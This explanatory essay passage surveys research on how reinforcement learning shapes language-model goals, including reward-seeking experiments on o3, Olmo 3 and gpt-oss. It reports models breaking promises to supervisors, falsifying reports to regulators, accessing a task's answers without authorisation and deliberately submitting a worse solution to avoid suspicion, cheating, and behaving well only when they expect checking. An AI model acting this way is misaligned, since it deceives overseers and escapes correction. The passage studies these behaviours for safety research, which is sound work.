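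Traits can also spread in training simply because they are correlated with success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare this to an experiment in which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

Soubki and colleagues show that the Price equation describes such changes in a language model. For a trait that anyone can read off an answer, such as agreement with the user, it becomes

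change in the trait's average level = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where *s* is how much of the trait an answer has, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user. If a step multiplies the probability of each of these answers by 1.06 and of every other answer by 0.96, the covariance is 0.024, and agreement rises to 42.4%. It doesn't matter whether the reward depends on agreement.

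To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, with about half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user about which of the four options was right. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right, trained the model three times in each condition, and then tested it on 512 questions with wrong hints.

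| Hints correct in training | Behaviour when the hint is wrong |
|---|---|
| No hints | Hint has almost no effect |
| 10% | Hint has almost no effect |
| 25% | Hint has almost no effect |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | Model follows almost every hint |

Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so following the hints beats guessing only if they are right more often than that. The model's behaviour changed when the hints' accuracy was somewhere between 25% and 50%, which is what we would expect if it was poor at arithmetic. Correct arithmetic would have scored 100%, so the model, unlike the agent in CoinRun, had not learned one of two goals that scored equally well. It had to answer with a single letter, which probably left it little room to calculate, so a more likely explanation is that its design was constrained or that the search got stuck.

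The Price equation estimated the change in hint-following to within 0.033. Because the equation is true by definition, this match shows only that the researchers could measure its terms accurately. They describe it as a way to account for changes that have already happened, not to forecast them.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an idea from population genetics to make forecasts. Its formula combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Suppose a behaviour's advantage doubles its odds every ten steps. If it begins in 1% of answers, it will reach half of them after about 66 steps, but if it begins in 0.01%, it will take about 133.

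Researchers used an equation from evolutionary theory to predict how much various parts of the reward would rise during training. They fitted one constant to a single training run and then predicted the gains in 318 runs. The correlation between the predicted and actual gains was 0.79. Using only measurements from before training, they could also predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. These predictions were useful to engineers, but they concerned behaviour rather than the goals behind it.

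### Whether more training brings the goal closer to the reward

In CoinRun, more varied training brought the agent's goal closer to what it was rewarded for. It is less clear whether this happens in general, or whether a system given enough training would pursue reward itself.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that we shouldn't assume a system trained with reward will seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not refer to reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats an example credited to Turner, in which an AI has learned to grab any trash that appears near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the habit, but its object is still trash. In the extreme case, a system could memorise the best action for every training task and score perfectly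 without any concept of reward.

In a thought experiment that points the other way, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers which humans evolution would favour if it continued for far longer. People today can understand fitness, so selection could in principle favour those who make it their goal. It could also favour people who love babies more, or people who want something else entirely and have children as a means to it.

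As in the earlier example of taste and reasoning, loving babies might be enough in a stable environment, but people who aimed at fitness could adjust better if the environment kept changing. A long and varied evolution might therefore favour people who aim at fitness itself.

Turner's argument and Carlsmith's thought experiment are compatible. Turner is right that reward doesn't automatically become a goal. But a language model can already think about how a task will be scored. If it sometimes does this and scores higher as a result, training will strengthen that way of thinking, just as it strengthens grabbing trash.

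### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it thinks about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. This is hard to detect because, when the reward matches what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that wants what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, the program that scores its answers.

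Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy read the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader rather than the users. The documents described what people and graders wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies could not be imitating behaviour they had read about in them.

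The contrast was necessary because a model that learns only its grader's preference may infer that users share it. In early trials without the contrast, models made this inference, and the method failed to identify whose preferences they had been trained to satisfy.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model. They tested three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. In the documents, the grader's preferred style conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership preferred, or with invented EU laws. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model chose the grader's preferred style more often at later stages. When the conflict was instead between two of the other three, the model's choices changed comparatively little across stages.

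They also tested whether the model's beliefs about the grader affected its honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the work. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after reading each set of documents.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
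|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke promises about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader wanted the task finished. Most of the difference therefore came from the documents that made it more honest. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

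The models had not received safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks but smaller and mixed on the other two. The method also failed part of its validation, because a different model that the researchers had trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the method may also be biased towards the grader. A constant bias would not explain why later stages of o3 followed the grader more.

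It is also uncertain how far the finding extends beyond o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, including their training tasks, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning will produce reward-seeking.

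### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It lets researchers measure the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common, and so test arguments that had mostly been informal. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

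*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, helps explain why. In it, a model can approach each task either with a habit suited to that kind of task or by working out what the grader will reward. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually earn a perfect score.

Suppose developers train a model on 100,000 attempts at tasks, divided equally among the kinds of task. The model gets 10,000 attempts to learn the right habit for each kind if there are ten kinds, but only ten attempts if there are 10,000. If working out what the grader rewards is a skill that carries over completely from one kind of task to another, every attempt that uses the skill improves it for all of them. More variety then makes separate habits harder to learn without slowing the learning of the general skill.

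This argument requires reward-seeking to carry over well between tasks and, in the toy model's main cases, to give the trained system an advantage at the start. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeking system do it, which its author calls unrealistic. A reader adds that arithmetic also carries over between tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward.

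Varied training should also favour trying to do what the user wants over narrow habits, if the grader always rewards it. The prediction is therefore that variety favours general strategies. Whether the model learns to seek reward in particular depends on which strategy it already tends to use, which one it can improve faster, and how often the grader makes mistakes. The o3 experiment can't settle whether variety has this effect, because it compares stages of one training run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks. *Physics of RL* suggests testing this more directly by training small models on different numbers of environments and measuring how much each skill carries over.

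### When pursuing the criterion is a failure

A reward-seeking model has no inner misalignment in the usual sense, but it can still be bad for developers if the reward doesn't match what they wanted.

Suppose a model completes 1,000 tasks, and on 20 of them the grader gives a point only for a faked result. A model that does honest work scores 980, while one that aims at the grader's approval scores 1,000. If the developers fix the 20 mistakes, both score 1,000, so the honest model never scores higher. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, so more varied tasks could teach it to prefer the coin. But more varied tasks can't lower the score of a model that accurately predicts what the grader will reward. Training may still produce an honest model if honesty is easier to learn or if the model was honest from the start.

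Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known boat-racing agent that spun in circles to collect points. It was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might decide not to cheat on a programming test because the grader would probably notice. It behaves as intended, but it might cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

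Learning to cheat may make a model more reward-seeking in general. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations, including reward-seeking, that training would favour as strongly as possible. It says there is no special reason to expect reward-seeking rather than the others, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. One way to avoid them is to tell the model during training that it may exploit a flawed task. Exploiting the flaw then counts as following instructions, so a model that wants to follow instructions can score as highly as one that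 wants reward. The same method prevented most of the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's study.

### Training language models by evolution

Researchers can also train a language model by a process closer to natural selection and compare the result with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to successfully use such a process, called an evolution strategy, to train all the parameters of models with billions of parameters. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a model, adds small random changes to each copy's parameters, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model's parameters in the direction of the changes that scored well, and repeats.

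The training method appears to have affected what the models learned. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers. Some models trained by reinforcement learning began to write short nonsense unless the researchers penalised them for diverging too far from the original model. The models trained by an evolution strategy did not do this, even without the penalty.

A possible explanation is that the two methods explore differently. Reinforcement learning samples different answers from the same model, so it can find and strengthen a single answer that exploits a flaw in the reward. An evolution strategy tests slightly different models and favours changes that help across a whole set of questions. This explanation is compatible with Whitelam and colleagues' proof that tiny mutations follow gradient descent on average, because the proof compares two ways of reducing the same error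 and does not cover differences in exploration.

The experiment doesn't show whether natural selection is more or less likely than reinforcement learning to produce proxy goals. An evolution strategy combines the changes from all its copies into one model, whereas animals compete and reproduce separately. The experiment also measured a behaviour, writing nonsense, which two models could both avoid while having different goals. A closer test would be to train some CoinRun agents with an evolution strategy and others with reinforcement learning, always placing the coin at the end of the level, then move the coin and count how many agents in each group ignored it.

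### How current models behave

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay critical of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that current language models largely behave as their developers trained them to. If training usually produced goals with little connection to what it rewarded, we might expect to have seen more signs of this by now. The essay also objects that a theory is of little use if good behaviour can never count as evidence against it.

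Some experiments support the critics by showing that good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can spread beyond the training tasks. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved its behaviour on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. After 100 training steps, the model did better on subjects it had not trained on and on general tests of alignment, and it better resisted prompts telling it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker for other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough to improve them or because they had less room for improvement.

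But current models do not always behave as intended. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

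Yudkowsky replies to such optimism that a model's friendly conversation is poor evidence of what guides its work. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), he compares the part of a model that talks with users to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted good relations and learned of the invasion of the Soviet Union only hours before it began. Yudkowsky bases this on his own observations of recent models, but Anthropic's 2025 study offers some experimental support. After the model had learned to cheat, the researchers gave it standard safety training with chat-like prompts. It then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent.

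Researchers can deal with this problem by testing what models do as well as what they say. A harder problem is that a reward-seeking model would behave well in any test where it expected good behaviour to be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised a test of reward-seeking and chose the users' preference because they thought the graders wanted this. A good result on such a test is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do if it believed no one was checking, or if it could stop people from correcting it.

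Soares expects the serious failures to appear only in those conditions, which makes his prediction hard to test safely. Experiments can still provide some evidence, contrary to the critics' charge that the prediction can't be tested at all. If reward-seeking explains why a model behaves well, changing its beliefs about what is rewarded should change its behaviour, as happened with the late version of o3. Unchanged behaviour, which is apparently what happened with Olmo 3, is evidence for the critics.
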